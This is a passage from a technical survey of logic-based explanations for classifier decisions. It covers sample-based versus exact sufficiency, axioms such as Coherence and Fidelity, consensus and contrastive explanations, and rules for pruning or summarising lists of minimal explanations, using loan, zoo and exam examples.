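A logic solver needs the classifier's internal details. The owner may not want to release these because they can reveal sensitive data (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025, *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*). Without them, the classifier is a black box. The explainer can submit inputs and see their classes but cannot reason about inputs it has not submitted. To check a set on the whole feature space, it would have to submit every input that fits the set, and the number of such inputs grows exponentially with the number of features left free.

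On a sample, the same check is one pass through a table of n inputs and m features, which takes time proportional to m × n. The inputs may come from the training data or from queries to the classifier. The deletion algorithm makes m such checks, but Marques-Silva and colleagues reduce the total time for one minimal explanation to about m × n. For each input of a different class, their algorithm counts the remaining features that distinguish it from the instance. It drops a feature unless doing so would reduce one of these counts to zero.

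The explanations are usually short. In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) explained decisions of random forests on 35 datasets with up to 1,617 features. The algorithm's explanations had 3.4 features on average, compared with 2.4 for the smallest explanations, and took 0.15 seconds to compute. The researchers found no counterexamples, but they searched the same sample that had produced the explanations, so they could not have found any.

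### A false explanation that hides a true one

Amgoud and colleagues show the problem with a classifier that assigns class 1 exactly when its two binary features differ:

| f₁ | f₂ | Class | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The instance is (0, 0). On the sample, {f₂ = 0} is sufficient because only the instance fits it. The empty set and {f₁ = 0} are not sufficient, because (0, 1) fits both and is in class 1. So {f₂ = 0} is the only minimal explanation on the sample, but it is false, because (1, 0), which is not in the sample, also has f₂ = 0 and is in class 1.

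The true explanation, {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0}, is also sufficient on the sample, but the explainer discards it because f₁ looks unnecessary there. Listing every minimal explanation doesn't help, because the list has only one entry.

Errors of this kind always make explanations too short. A set that is sufficient on the whole feature space has no counterexample in the sample either, so it contains a minimal sample-based explanation. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) prove this in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*. The true explanation is therefore always one of the sample-based ones, possibly with features added, but the reader can't tell which features to add. Minimality discards only redundant sets when sufficiency is exact, but on a sample it may discard a larger set whose extra features make the explanation true.

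### Four more axioms

Three of Amgoud and colleagues' ten axioms concern such errors, and they add a further property, Fidelity. In the table, L(v, D) is the set of explanations the explainer returns for instance v when given sample D.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No possible input fits explanations of two different classes | If κ(v) ≠ κ(w), E ∈ L(v, D) and E′ ∈ L(w, D), then no y ∈ F has E ∪ E′ ⊆ y |
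| Monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never removes an explanation | If D ⊆ D′, then L(v, D) ⊆ L(v, D′) |
| Counter-Monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never adds an explanation | If D ⊆ D′, then L(v, D′) ⊆ L(v, D) |
| Fidelity | The explainer returns every set that is sufficient on the whole feature space | L(v, F) for the explainer of all sufficient sets ⊆ L(v, D) |

An explainer that returns every minimal explanation, as judged on the sample, violates all four properties. In the two-feature example, adding the input (1, 0) to the sample removes {f₂ = 0} from the output and adds {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0}, which breaks both Monotonicity and Counter-Monotonicity. The output for the smaller sample also breaks Fidelity because it lacks the true explanation.

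An explainer that returns every set that is sufficient on the sample does better. Enlarging the sample can only add counterexamples, so the output can only shrink, and the truly sufficient sets always remain. The explainer satisfies Counter-Monotonicity and Fidelity, but it also returns sets that are sufficient only on the sample, without distinguishing them from the truly sufficient ones.

Like Completeness, Fidelity demands padded sets, so even an explainer that returned exactly the true minimal explanations would violate it.

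Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier use loans to illustrate a violation of Coherence. Suppose a lender explains one approval by the applicant being 45 or younger, and one refusal by the applicant earning 50,000 or less. A 30-year-old who earns 40,000 fits both explanations. The lender can't both approve and refuse this person, so at least one of the explanations is false.

### Why short explanations clash

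No explainer can satisfy Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility together. In other words, if every instance in the sample gets an explanation made of its own values, and no explanation contains a value that looks unnecessary on the sample, some explanations will clash. Amgoud and colleagues prove this with a sample of three inputs:

| f₁ | f₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
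| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose an explainer satisfies all four axioms.

1. Its explanations have no counterexamples in the sample. If an explanation E of one input also fitted an input y of another class, Success would require an explanation E′ of y, and Feasibility would make E′ consist of y's own values. Then y would fit both E and E′, which Coherence forbids.
2. For (0, 1), the only sets without a counterexample are {f₂ = 1} and {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1}. Irreducibility rules out the larger one, so the explainer must return {f₂ = 1}.
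3. By the same reasoning, it must return {f₁ = 1} for (1, 0).
4. The input (1, 1) fits both explanations, although they are for different classes. This contradicts Coherence.

Without the third input in the table, the explainer could have avoided a clash by returning {f₁ = 0} for the first input and {f₁ = 1} for the second.

Clashes are normal in practice. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier used five datasets with few enough features that they could build the whole feature space. They drew samples of different sizes and counted the minimal explanations that did not clash with any other.

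| Share of the feature space in the sample | Explanations without a clash, lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% to 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.04% to 3.5% |
| 75% | 2.8% to 16.4% |
| 93.75% | 39% to 67% |

They treat the explanations without a clash as the correct ones. This is only roughly right, because one of two clashing explanations may still be true, and an explanation can be false without clashing with any other. In the two-feature example, the sample gives {f₂ = 0} for class 0 and {f₂ = 1} for class 1. These don't clash, because no input fits both, but both are false.

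They also note that the figures may overstate the problem if realistic inputs occupy only a small part of the feature space, because many clashes would then involve inputs that never occur. But it is usually hard to know which inputs are realistic.

One way to avoid clashing explanations is to give up Success and leave some decisions unexplained. An explainer that discarded every clashing explanation explained no instances in any of the five datasets. A less drastic explainer found the collections of non-clashing explanations that covered the most instances, and kept only the explanations common to all of those collections. It explained between 14% and 96% of the instances, depending on the dataset.

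### Antelopes and crows

Amgoud and colleagues prefer to give up Irreducibility and keep Success and Coherence. They compare two ways of doing so on a dataset of 101 zoo animals, which has 16 features and seven classes, such as mammal and bird.

On this sample, {milk} is a minimal explanation of why the antelope is a mammal, because every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal. Likewise, {feathers} is a minimal explanation of why the crow is a bird. No animal in the data has both milk and feathers, but the feature space contains such inputs, and the two explanations assign them different classes. This clash seems harmless, since nobody will ask the classifier about a feathered animal that gives milk. But the sample doesn't show which missing combinations will never come up, so the explainer would also ignore an unusual loan applicant whose combination of features is missing from the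 data.

Their first remedy is the irrefutable explainer. It keeps a set only if the set is sufficient on the sample and clashes with no set that is sufficient for another class, whether or not the explainer would have returned that other set. The whole instance always qualifies, so every decision gets an explanation. For the antelope, they found an irrefutable explanation with 14 of the 16 features, including that the animal has four legs, has a tail and is not venomous. Such a long list tells a reader little, but removing any one of the 14 features would make the set no longer irrefutable.

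Even this length doesn't buy a guarantee. In the two-feature example, {f₂ = 0} is irrefutable on the sample, and it is still false.

The second remedy is to explain a surrogate, a simpler classifier that agrees with the real one on every input in the sample. The surrogate is explained on the whole feature space. A suitable decision tree always exists, because a tree can keep adding tests until it separates all the inputs in the sample. For the zoo data, the standard tree-learning program ID3 produced a tree that tests for milk first. The resulting explanation is {milk} for the antelope and {no milk, feathers} for the crow. Both explanations are short, and they can't conflict because no animal can satisfy both.

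An explanation computed from a decision tree trained on a sample explains the tree, which may disagree with the classifier. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example with four binary features. The sample has three inputs in class 1 (1000, 1100 and 1111) and four in class 0 (0000, 0010, 0011 and 0110). A tree trained on these seven inputs tests only the first feature, so its explanation for 1111 is {f₁ = 1}. But the classifier puts three of the eight possible inputs with f₁ = 1 in class 0.

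Amgoud and colleagues also prove that if an explainer satisfies Feasibility, Success and Coherence, then some classifier agrees with the real one on the sample and makes all the explanations true. In the two-feature example, that classifier returns f₂. They argue for Coherence on the ground that explanations should not be erroneous, but being true of a classifier that might have produced the sample is a much weaker property than being true of the classifier that made the decision.

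### Explanations that hold for every possible classifier

In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) require explanations to be true of every classifier that agrees with the sample. They start from whole inputs and combine them using the consensus rule from propositional logic.

Suppose a feature f has possible values a₁, …, aₖ, and for each aⱼ, f = aⱼ together with some further values Γⱼ guarantees class c. Then Γ₁, …, Γₖ together guarantee class c without f, as long as they don't contradict each other, because f must take one of its values and the original guarantee for that value then applies.

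Their example has three binary features and six of the eight possible inputs:

| f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The instance is (0, 0, 0). The first two inputs differ only in f₃ and have the same class, so the rule gives {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0}. The first and fourth differ only in f₁, so the rule also gives {f₂ = 0, f₃ = 0}. Further combinations produce nothing new, so these two are the instance's only consensus-based explanations apart from the whole instance.

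The ordinary minimal explanations on this sample are {f₁ = 0} and {f₂ = 0, f₃ = 0}. The consensus rule doesn't produce {f₁ = 0}, because that set also fits (0, 1, 0), which is missing from the sample. {f₁ = 0} is true if the classifier puts that input in class 0 and false otherwise, and the sample can't be used to determine which.

This holds in general. Mencía and colleagues prove that a set is a consensus-based explanation exactly when every input that fits it is in the sample and has the right class:

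- Each use of the rule produces a set that fits only inputs already covered by the sets it combines. The process starts from single inputs in the sample, so it never reaches an input outside it.
- Conversely, if the sample contains every input that fits a set, the rule can build the set from those inputs by removing the free features one at a time.

If the sample contains every input that fits an explanation, no classifier that agrees with the sample can contradict that explanation. Otherwise, some such classifier puts a missing input in another class. For the same reason, consensus-based explanations are the only sample-based ones certain to remain valid as the sample grows, so they satisfy Monotonicity. They also satisfy Coherence, since true explanations of different classes never fit the same input.

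The explanations {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0} and {f₂ = 0, f₃ = 0} are both certain to be sufficient, but only the second is certain to be minimal. In the first, f₂ is unnecessary if (0, 1, 0) turns out to be in class 0. The second is minimal because the sample contains a counterexample to each smaller set: (1, 1, 0) for {f₃ = 0} and (1, 0, 1) for {f₂ = 0}.

### The price of certainty

Consensus-based explanations are easy to find. To test a set, a program counts the inputs in the sample that fit it and have the right class, then compares that count with the number of possible inputs that fit. In the example, {f₁ = 0} fits four possible inputs, but the sample contains only three of them, so the set fails.

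Listing all consensus-based explanations is also quick. For each one, the sample must contain an input that agrees with the instance on exactly the features in the explanation. The program therefore compares the instance with each input of the same class, notes the features on which they agree, and tests that set. A decision can't have more of these explanations than the sample has inputs, and listing them takes time proportional to n² × m. The program can then pick the smallest from the list, whereas finding a smallest ordinary explanation on a sample is NP-hard.

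Such an explanation covers only inputs already in the sample. Anyone with the sample could look up their classes, and the explanation can't be used to predict the class of a new input. It also has to be long unless the sample is enormous, because each yes-or-no feature it leaves out doubles the number of inputs the sample must contain. With 36 such features, the sample would have to contain 2³³ inputs, or about 8.6 billion, to allow an explanation of three features.

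Mencía and colleagues measured this on three datasets: the zoo animals without duplicates, chess endgames, and car ratings that cover every possible input.

| | Zoo | Chess | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Inputs in the sample | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Consensus-based explanations per decision, on average | 3.0 | 11.9 | 24.1 |
| Features in a decision's smallest explanation, on average | 15.0 | 33.7 | 2.1 |
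| Features in the smallest explanation of all | 14 | 31 | 1 |
| Average time per decision | 0.0005 s | 2.13 s | 0.22 s |

The explanations are short only for the car data, where the sample is the whole feature space and the explanations match the true sufficient sets. When the researchers started from 5% of the car data and added inputs at random, the explanations shortened mostly near the end. They suggest that choosing inputs close to the instance would work better. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) treats an explanation as a rule to be learned from data and gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

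Long explanations can still help rule features out. A feature missing from even one consensus-based explanation is certainly not necessary for the decision. This check identified at least one unnecessary feature for 73% of the zoo animals and 94% of the chess positions.

### Contrastive explanations are safer

A sample gives much firmer evidence about what can change a decision. If an input in the sample has a different class from the instance, then changing the features on which the two differ is enough to change the decision, and this remains true however many inputs are added to the sample later.

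Marques-Silva and colleagues use this to find all the contrastive explanations on a sample. For each input of a different class, they list the set of features on which it differs from the instance, then discard every set that contains another. There are at most as many contrastive explanations as inputs in the sample, and finding them all takes time proportional to m × n².

In the four-feature example, the instance is 1111. The four inputs in class 0 differ from it on {f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄}, {f₁, f₂, f₄}, {f₁, f₂} and {f₁, f₄}. The first two sets each contain the last two, so only the last two matter. By hitting-set duality, which also holds on a sample, the minimal explanations are {f₁} and {f₂, f₄}.

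With all 16 inputs, the contrastive explanations are {f₂} and {f₁, f₄}, and the minimal abductive explanations are {f₁, f₂} and {f₂, f₄}. The contrastive explanation {f₁, f₂} from the sample was larger than necessary, but changing both features does change the class. The abductive explanation {f₁} from the sample was wrong, because fixing f₁ alone does not guarantee the class. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore call sample-based contrastive explanations pessimistic and sample-based abductive explanations optimistic.

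Their result also simplifies the listing of minimal explanations. A program can finish the contrastive list first and then compute its minimal hitting sets, instead of searching for both kinds together. The best known algorithm with a guaranteed running time for computing the hitting sets takes slightly more than polynomial time in the combined size of the two lists. The list of hitting sets can still be far longer than the contrastive list, as it was for the tree with main and backup questions.

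In tests on 30 datasets with up to 250 features and more than a million inputs, finding all the contrastive explanations took over 250 seconds for seven datasets, and almost nine hours for the slowest. After that, listing 10,000 minimal explanations never took more than 140 seconds, but the program cannot determine which of them are true.

This matters for the bias test, which clears a decision if at least one minimal explanation contains no protected feature. Suppose f₂ is protected in the four-feature example. The complete list from the sample includes {f₁}, so an auditor would clear the decision. But the decision is biased, because changing f₂ alone moves the instance to class 0. A contrastive explanation containing only protected features would have proved the bias, but this sample is too small to yield one.

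An auditor who can query the classifier doesn't have to rely on a sample. If the only protected feature is yes-or-no, the sufficiency check for whether a decision is biased takes one query. Mencía and colleagues also use queries to find necessary features, by changing one feature at a time to each of its other values. For an animal in the zoo data, 20 queries would be enough to determine which of the 16 features are necessary, although the feature space has 196,608 inputs.

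## Which minimal explanations can be left out?

An explainer may find far more minimal explanations than anyone will read, even when it can check each one against the classifier. It can shorten the list in four ways, each of which hides something different. It can drop explanations that known facts about the features make redundant, show only the smallest, follow the recipient's preferences, or show one explanation and give others on request.

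### Constraints between features

Cooper and Amgoud study decisions for which some combinations of feature values are impossible. One of their example classifiers has two features, gender and pregnancy, and outputs "yes" for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. A pregnant woman's "yes" has two minimal explanations, {Woman} and {Pregnant}. In this example only women can be pregnant, so {Woman} already guarantees a "yes" for everyone {Pregnant} applies to.

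To detect such cases, they compare what the explanations cover. The coverage of a set E consists of the possible inputs that fit it:

cov(E) = {x ∈ F: x is possible and E ⊆ x}

A set E′ subsumes E if cov(E) ⊆ cov(E′). It strictly subsumes E if it also covers some possible input that E does not. A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient set that no other sufficient set strictly subsumes. {Woman} covers all women and {Pregnant} covers only some of them, so only {Woman} qualifies.

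The rule keeps the wider explanation because its guarantee includes the narrower one's. A reader who knows the constraints can still work out every sufficient set, because a set of the instance's values is sufficient exactly when some explanation on the shortened list subsumes it.

If every combination of values is possible, the rule drops no minimal explanation. Given any two minimal explanations, each contains a value that the other lacks, so each fits some input that the other doesn't. The loan applicant would still see all three explanations.

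Two explanations can also cover the same inputs. Suppose a register marks people as voters if and only if they are adults and citizens. Then {Voter}, {Adult, Citizen} and {Voter, Adult, Citizen} all cover the same people, and if one of them is a coverage-based explanation, so are the other two. Cooper and Amgoud first drop any set that contains a smaller coverage-based explanation, which removes the set with all three values. They then keep one representative of each group with the same coverage and call it a "preferred" explanation. The definition allows either {Voter} or {Adult, Citizen}, so the choice of representative determines whether the reader sees citizenship mentioned.

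The rule can shorten a list enormously. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier's decision depends on a single feature, which is "yes" exactly when enough of the other features are "yes". That feature could be passing an exam with 20 questions and a pass mark of ten. If a student answers every question correctly, any ten of those answers guarantee a pass, so there are "20 choose 10", or 184,756, minimal explanations made up of answers, plus {Passed}. (Their formula would give 352,716, because it counts the pass as one of the answers to choose from.) {Passed} covers everyone who passed, whichever questions they got right, so it strictly subsumes all the others and is the only explanation left.

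The shortened list no longer shows that ten correct answers are enough. A student who wants to know how to pass needs this fact, even though it is about the exam and not the classifier.

### The widest explanation may not be the smallest

Suppose a university admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have good grades. It also records whether they won a prize, which only people with both can win. An applicant with all three has two minimal explanations:

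| Explanation | Features | Possible applicants it covers |
|---|---|---|
| {Prize} | 1 | Prizewinners |
| {Exam, Grades} | 2 | Prizewinners, and everyone else with the exam and good grades |

{Prize} is the smallest explanation, but {Exam, Grades} strictly subsumes it. The coverage rule therefore drops {Prize}, which a rule based on size would keep. A reader who saw only {Prize} might think that admission required a prize, though the classifier doesn't use the prize.

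*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025) takes the search for wide coverage further by looking for the most general "inflated" explanations, which replace exact values with ranges. For the loan applicant, an inflated explanation could give the age as "over 20" instead of "30", showing the age limit that {Age, Purpose} leaves out.

### When the coverage rule misleads

Leaving out {Pregnant} can change the result of the test for bias. By Darwiche and Hirth's definition, the pregnant woman's "yes" is unbiased with respect to gender, because {Pregnant} does not contain gender. Changing only her gender would produce an impossible input. Without {Pregnant}, the only remaining explanation contains gender, so the decision looks biased.

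Sonna and Grastien's definition gives the same answer for the full list and the shortened one. They would count {Pregnant} as biased too, because it fits only women. More generally, if an explanation leaves out gender and fits both men and women, any explanation that subsumes it does too. An auditor who plans to use the shortened list should therefore use their definition.

The rule also depends on the constraints being true. In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) mine rules from data and use them to generate abductive explanations. Some patterns in data are accidental. The German credit data include no single women who borrowed money for a car, but a bank could still receive an application from one. If the explainer treated this pattern as a constraint, its explanation could guarantee her a decision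 that the classifier would not make.

Judging coverage on a sample creates the same danger, because it amounts to assuming all other inputs are impossible. Cooper and Amgoud give a classifier that assigns class 1 if f₁ and f₂ are both 1, or if f₃ and f₄ are both 1. Their sample contains 0011, 1101 and 1111 in class 1, and 0100, 0101 and 0110 in class 0. For the instance 1111, the minimal explanations on this sample are {f₁}, which is false, and {f₃, f₄}, which is true. Neither subsumes the other, so the rule keeps both. But if 0011 were missing from the sample, {f₁} would strictly subsume {f₃, f₄}, and the rule would keep only the false explanation.

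### What the coverage rule costs

Checking coverage is harder than checking sufficiency. A program can show that a set is not sufficient by finding one counterexample. To show that a sufficient set is not a coverage-based explanation, it has to find a wider set and show that the wider set has no counterexample, which requires a second hard search inside the first. The table gives Cooper and Amgoud's results for an arbitrary classifier whose internals are known.

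| Type of explanation | Checking a given set | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set | coNP-complete | Easy, because the whole instance is sufficient |
| Minimal explanation | Polynomially many calls to a solver for NP problems | The same |
| Coverage-based, minimal coverage-based or "preferred" | Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level harder than coNP | Polynomially many calls to a solver for problems at this higher level |
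| Any of these, on a sample | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

The algorithm starts with the whole instance and repeatedly replaces the current set with a sufficient set that strictly subsumes it. Each replacement implies fewer of the instance's values than the last, so with m features this takes at most m rounds. Making the result minimal takes up to 2m more calls to an ordinary logic solver. On a sample of n inputs, the whole search takes time proportional to at most n² × m².

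These results concern finding a single explanation. The rule shortens the list of explanations, but Cooper and Amgoud say that listing all the "preferred" ones efficiently is still an open problem.

### Showing only the smallest

Showing the loan applicant only the smallest explanations keeps {Credit} and {Bank} but drops {Age, Purpose}. The applicant gets two sound reasons for the approval but no sign that the classifier uses age.

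In Shih and colleagues' admissions example, the rule leaves only work experience and grades. This makes both look necessary, but the two larger explanations show that the student would have been admitted without either one.

An explanation's size also depends on how the lender records its data. If the lender stored "over 20 and borrowing for education" as a single yes-or-no feature, its decisions would stay the same, but the explanation that the rule now drops would be as small as the other two.

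Smallest explanations are hard to find and to recognise, even for decision trees. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *EXPLAINER* that checking whether a given explanation of a tree's decision is a smallest one is coNP-hard. To confirm that it is, a program must rule out every smaller set of features, including sets that share none with the explanation.

Linear models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the features and compare it with a threshold, are an exception. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) extends a fast method for these models to classifiers with a reject option, which answer "yes" for high scores and "no" for low scores, and make no decision in between.

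Suppose the score is 4a + 2b + c, where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and a "yes" requires a score of at least 3. The instance has the value 1 for all three features. With nothing fixed, the score could be as low as 0. Fixing a raises this minimum by 4, b by 2 and c by 1. The method adds features in order of how much they raise the minimum, largest first, and stops when it reaches the threshold. Here it stops at {a}, so it never finds the decision's other minimal explanation, {b, c}. The method always finds an explanation of the smallest possible size, because the k features with the largest gains raise the minimum at least as much as any other k features. Most of the running time is spent sorting the features, and it grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

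When the model makes no decision, an explanation has to keep the score between two thresholds. A feature that does a lot to raise the minimum score may do little to lower the maximum, so a single ranking no longer works. Fernandes and Rocha state the problem as an integer program, with a variable for each feature that is 1 if the explanation includes the feature and 0 if not. This problem is NP-hard in general, but solving it took under 6 milliseconds on average for nine of their ten test datasets and 167 milliseconds for the tenth, which contains images of handwritten digits. An earlier method, which finds minimal explanations that may not be the smallest, took about 65 seconds for the same images because it solves a separate problem for every feature.

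The table compares the average number of features in the explanations from the two methods.

| Dataset | All features | Decided: smallest; earlier method | Undecided: smallest; earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.7; 1.7 | 2.0; 2.0 |
| Credit card | 29 | 15.8; 20.3 | 17.3; 20.4 |
| Spambase | 57 | 28.2; 30.2 | 44.0; 48.9 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.3; 52.4 | 39.3; 48.8 |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 784 | 253; 361 | 533; 573 |

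Even a smallest explanation can be too long to read. For one digit that the model left undecided, the new method's explanation contained 417 pixels and the earlier method's contained 495. Some of the reported averages also need checking. For undecided cases in the heart disease data, the supposedly smallest explanations average 6.84 features and the earlier method's average 6.61, which is impossible if both methods explained the same cases under the same conditions.

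Ties can also leave the reader with a long list. If the exam classifier counted the 20 answers itself and had no separate feature for passing, the perfect student would have 184,756 smallest explanations, each with ten answers. Such a classifier is a linear model with equal weights, so the fast method would find one of these explanations immediately, but which one would depend on how the program breaks ties. The tree with main and backup questions has the same problem.

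### Following the recipient's preferences

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2022), in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests*, argue that some explanations are better than others, and that which ones are better often depends on the person who asked. They let that person state preferences in four ways:

- choose which features an explanation may contain, for example to avoid those that are hard to understand or impossible to change;
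- set a condition that the explanation must satisfy;
- rank the features in layers, so that an advantage in a lower layer can't make up for a disadvantage in a higher one;
- give each feature a cost and ask for the explanation with the lowest total.

Suppose the loan applicant would rather not discuss money and gives Credit and Bank a weight of 3 each, and Age and Purpose a weight of 1 each. {Age, Purpose} has a total weight of 2 and each of the other explanations has a total of 3, so the applicant sees {Age, Purpose}, which the size rule would leave out. If all the weights were equal, the explanations with the lowest total weight would be the smallest ones.

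The deletion algorithm is enough for some of these preferences. If the recipient allows only certain features, the algorithm can start from those. If the recipient ranks the features, the algorithm can try deleting the least wanted first.

Random forests are harder, because even one minimal explanation is difficult to compute. Audemard and colleagues therefore use majoritary reasons. A majoritary reason is a set of the instance's values that guarantees the votes of more than half of the trees, and would no longer do so if it lost any of its values. It always guarantees the decision, but it may contain a value that the decision doesn't need. Suppose a forest has three trees:

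- The first votes "yes" if a = 1.
- The second votes "yes" if b = 1.
- The third votes "yes" if b = 0.

For the instance a = 1, b = 1, the set {a} is sufficient, because whenever a = 1, the first tree and one of the last two vote "yes". But {a} guarantees the vote of only one particular tree, the first, so the majoritary reason is {a, b}.

The deletion algorithm finds a majoritary reason quickly by checking the trees one at a time. The redundancy seems to matter little in practice. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2022) reports that minimal explanations were slightly larger than the majoritary reasons found by this algorithm, and much larger than the smallest majoritary reasons.

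Audemard and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for finding a preferred majoritary reason under the first three kinds of preference. With costs, the problem is NP-hard, and they use a solver for weighted MaxSAT, which looks for the way to satisfy a set of logical conditions at the lowest total cost. In their experiments, there were sometimes far fewer preferred majoritary reasons than majoritary reasons, so in some cases all the preferred ones can be listed even though a complete list is infeasible.

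A recipient can also state a preference by giving examples. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* describes explanations that must cover given reference instances, or as many of them as possible. An applicant could ask for an explanation that also applies to a friend who got the loan. This requirement raises the complexity to that of Cooper and Amgoud's coverage rule.

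The information a preference hides depends on who set the preference and how much they knew. An applicant who excludes age because it seems irrelevant will not learn that the classifier uses it. If every explanation includes age, however, the explainer should report that the decision is biased with respect to age. The preferences may also not be the recipient's own. The software library PyXAI lets users exclude features or assign costs to them, but according to PyXAI's *Preferences* it can also set the costs from Shapley values, the importance scores that SHAP calculates. The result then reflects those scores rather than the recipient's view of what is important.

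### Giving another explanation on request

An explainer can also let the recipient decide when to stop. Arenas and colleagues show how to ask for a second explanation in ExplAIner, a language for querying classifiers with yes-or-no features. Its queries can compare two sets by inclusion or by size, and can check whether every input that fits a set gets a "yes" or whether every such input gets a "no". An older language, FOIL, could define a minimal explanation but not a smallest one, because it could not compare sizes.

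Suppose E₁ is an explanation that the recipient has already seen. The query asks for a set E that meets two conditions, and from which no feature can go without breaking one of them:

Suff(E) ∧ E₁ ⊈ E

The hitting-set algorithm uses the second condition to block explanations it has already found, so the answer is again a minimal explanation in the ordinary sense.

If the loan applicant has seen {Bank}, the query excludes the eight sufficient sets that contain Bank. The minimal sets among the remaining five are {Credit} and {Age, Purpose}, so the answer is one of these. A third request would also exclude the sets that contain this second answer.

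Arenas and colleagues prove that a program can answer the query with a polynomial number of calls to a logic solver if the sufficiency check is quick, as it is for decision trees. The program first uses the solver to check whether any suitable set exists, and builds one by settling one feature at a time. It then searches for a smaller suitable set, and repeats this until none exists. For a tree, a program can find a second explanation without a solver, so the solver becomes useful only as the list of explanations to avoid grows.

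The language also allows requests that combine several conditions, such as a set that explains two people's decisions at once. Arenas and colleagues give an ordering that disregards a chosen feature, such as gender, when comparing explanations. If the loan applicant's query disregarded age, {Credit} and {Age, Credit} would count as equally good, and the program could return the second even though age is unnecessary. The query has to exclude age explicitly to keep it out.

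If an applicant sees {Bank}, asks for another explanation, receives {Credit} and stops, they will still not know that age can matter. The provider chooses the order of the explanations, so it can leave the most revealing one until last. It would help if the applicant could also ask for an explanation that contains a particular feature.

### What each omission rests on

The four rules differ in whether the reader can recover the explanations they leave out. The table assumes that every combination of the loan applicant's features is possible, and uses the costs from the example above.

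| Rule | The omission rests on | What the loan applicant sees | Can the reader recover the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest coverage | Logic | All three explanations | Yes, by knowing the constraints |
| Fewest features | Size | {Credit}, {Bank} | No |
| Recipient's preferences | A preference | {Age, Purpose} | No, except by changing the preferences |
| On request | The recipient's decision to stop | One explanation, then others | Yes, by continuing to ask |

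Only the coverage rule can justify omitting an explanation on the grounds that another one already includes the same guarantee. This makes it the safest rule to apply without consulting the reader, as long as the constraints are true and the reader knows them. It may still leave thousands of explanations, so an explainer will often need a second rule, and the order in which the two are applied then matters. For the prizewinning applicant, applying the coverage rule first leaves {Exam, Grades}, which shows what the university requires. Choosing by size first leaves {Prize}, and the coverage rule can't then restore {Exam, Grades}, the wider explanation, because it has already been removed.

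## Can the full set be summarised without misleading?

An explainer can also summarise all the minimal explanations as one logical formula, a list of the features that matter, or a score for each feature. The formula loses no information, but it can be too long to read. Lists and scores stay short however many explanations there are, but decisions with quite different explanations can have the same list and scores.

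### One formula for all the explanations

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its minimal explanations joined by "or". For the loan applicant, it is:

Credit ∨ Bank ∨ (Age ∧ Purpose)

Each name stands for the applicant's own value, so "Credit" means a score of 750. Darwiche and Hirth prove that the prime implicants of this formula are exactly the minimal explanations. A program can therefore recover the full list from any equivalent formula, which leaves the explainer free to choose the shortest. Greg's two explanations both contain the entrance exam, so his complete reason becomes:

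Exam ∧ (Applied before ∨ Work experience)

This is easy to put into words: Greg passed the exam, and he has also applied before or has work experience.

The formula can also show whether the decision would change if a fact were different. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers accepts a rich hometown as one of the further conditions. Susan's complete reason is then Exam ∧ (Grades ∨ Hometown). The classifier would still have admitted her without high grades, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

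Rewriting can make the formula much shorter. In the tree with 20 main questions and 20 backup questions, the decision for one applicant had 1,048,576 minimal explanations. The complete reason can be written using each of the 41 questions once, as the final question together with the main question or its backup from each of the 20 pairs.

This shorter form comes from the contrastive explanations. Each one becomes a condition that at least one of its features keeps its value, and "and" joins the conditions. The loan applicant's two contrastive explanations give:

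(Credit ∨ Bank ∨ Age) ∧ (Credit ∨ Bank ∨ Purpose)

Darwiche and Ji call these conditions necessary reasons. If a change to the input violates one of them, either the decision or the reason for it changes.

A decision tree never has more of these conditions than leaves, but even then the result may not be readable. In the trees that Audemard and colleagues trained, a typical Compas decision has 13 conditions, typically with two features each, which a patient reader could get through. A typical Adult decision has 201, typically with four features each, and few people would read them all.

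The length also depends on which terms the formula may use. In the exam with 20 questions and a pass mark of ten, the perfect student has 184,756 minimal explanations and 167,960 contrastive ones, so neither list gives a short formula. If the formula may use counting, the full set can be described in six words, "any ten of the 20 answers".

A complete reason explains a single decision, not the classifier's whole rule. For example, the same classifier admits both Greg and Susan, but Susan does not satisfy Greg's complete reason. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a broader formula, the "general reason", which can yield weaker conditions that are more informative about the decision. For the loan applicant, such a condition could be a score above 700 instead of exactly 750.

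### Lists of necessary and relevant features

A shorter summary lists only the necessary features, which appear in every minimal explanation, and the relevant ones, which appear in at least one. Audemard and colleagues propose this for decisions with too many explanations to show. One image of a handwritten digit had 19,115,685 minimal explanations, but only six necessary pixels and 94 relevant ones.

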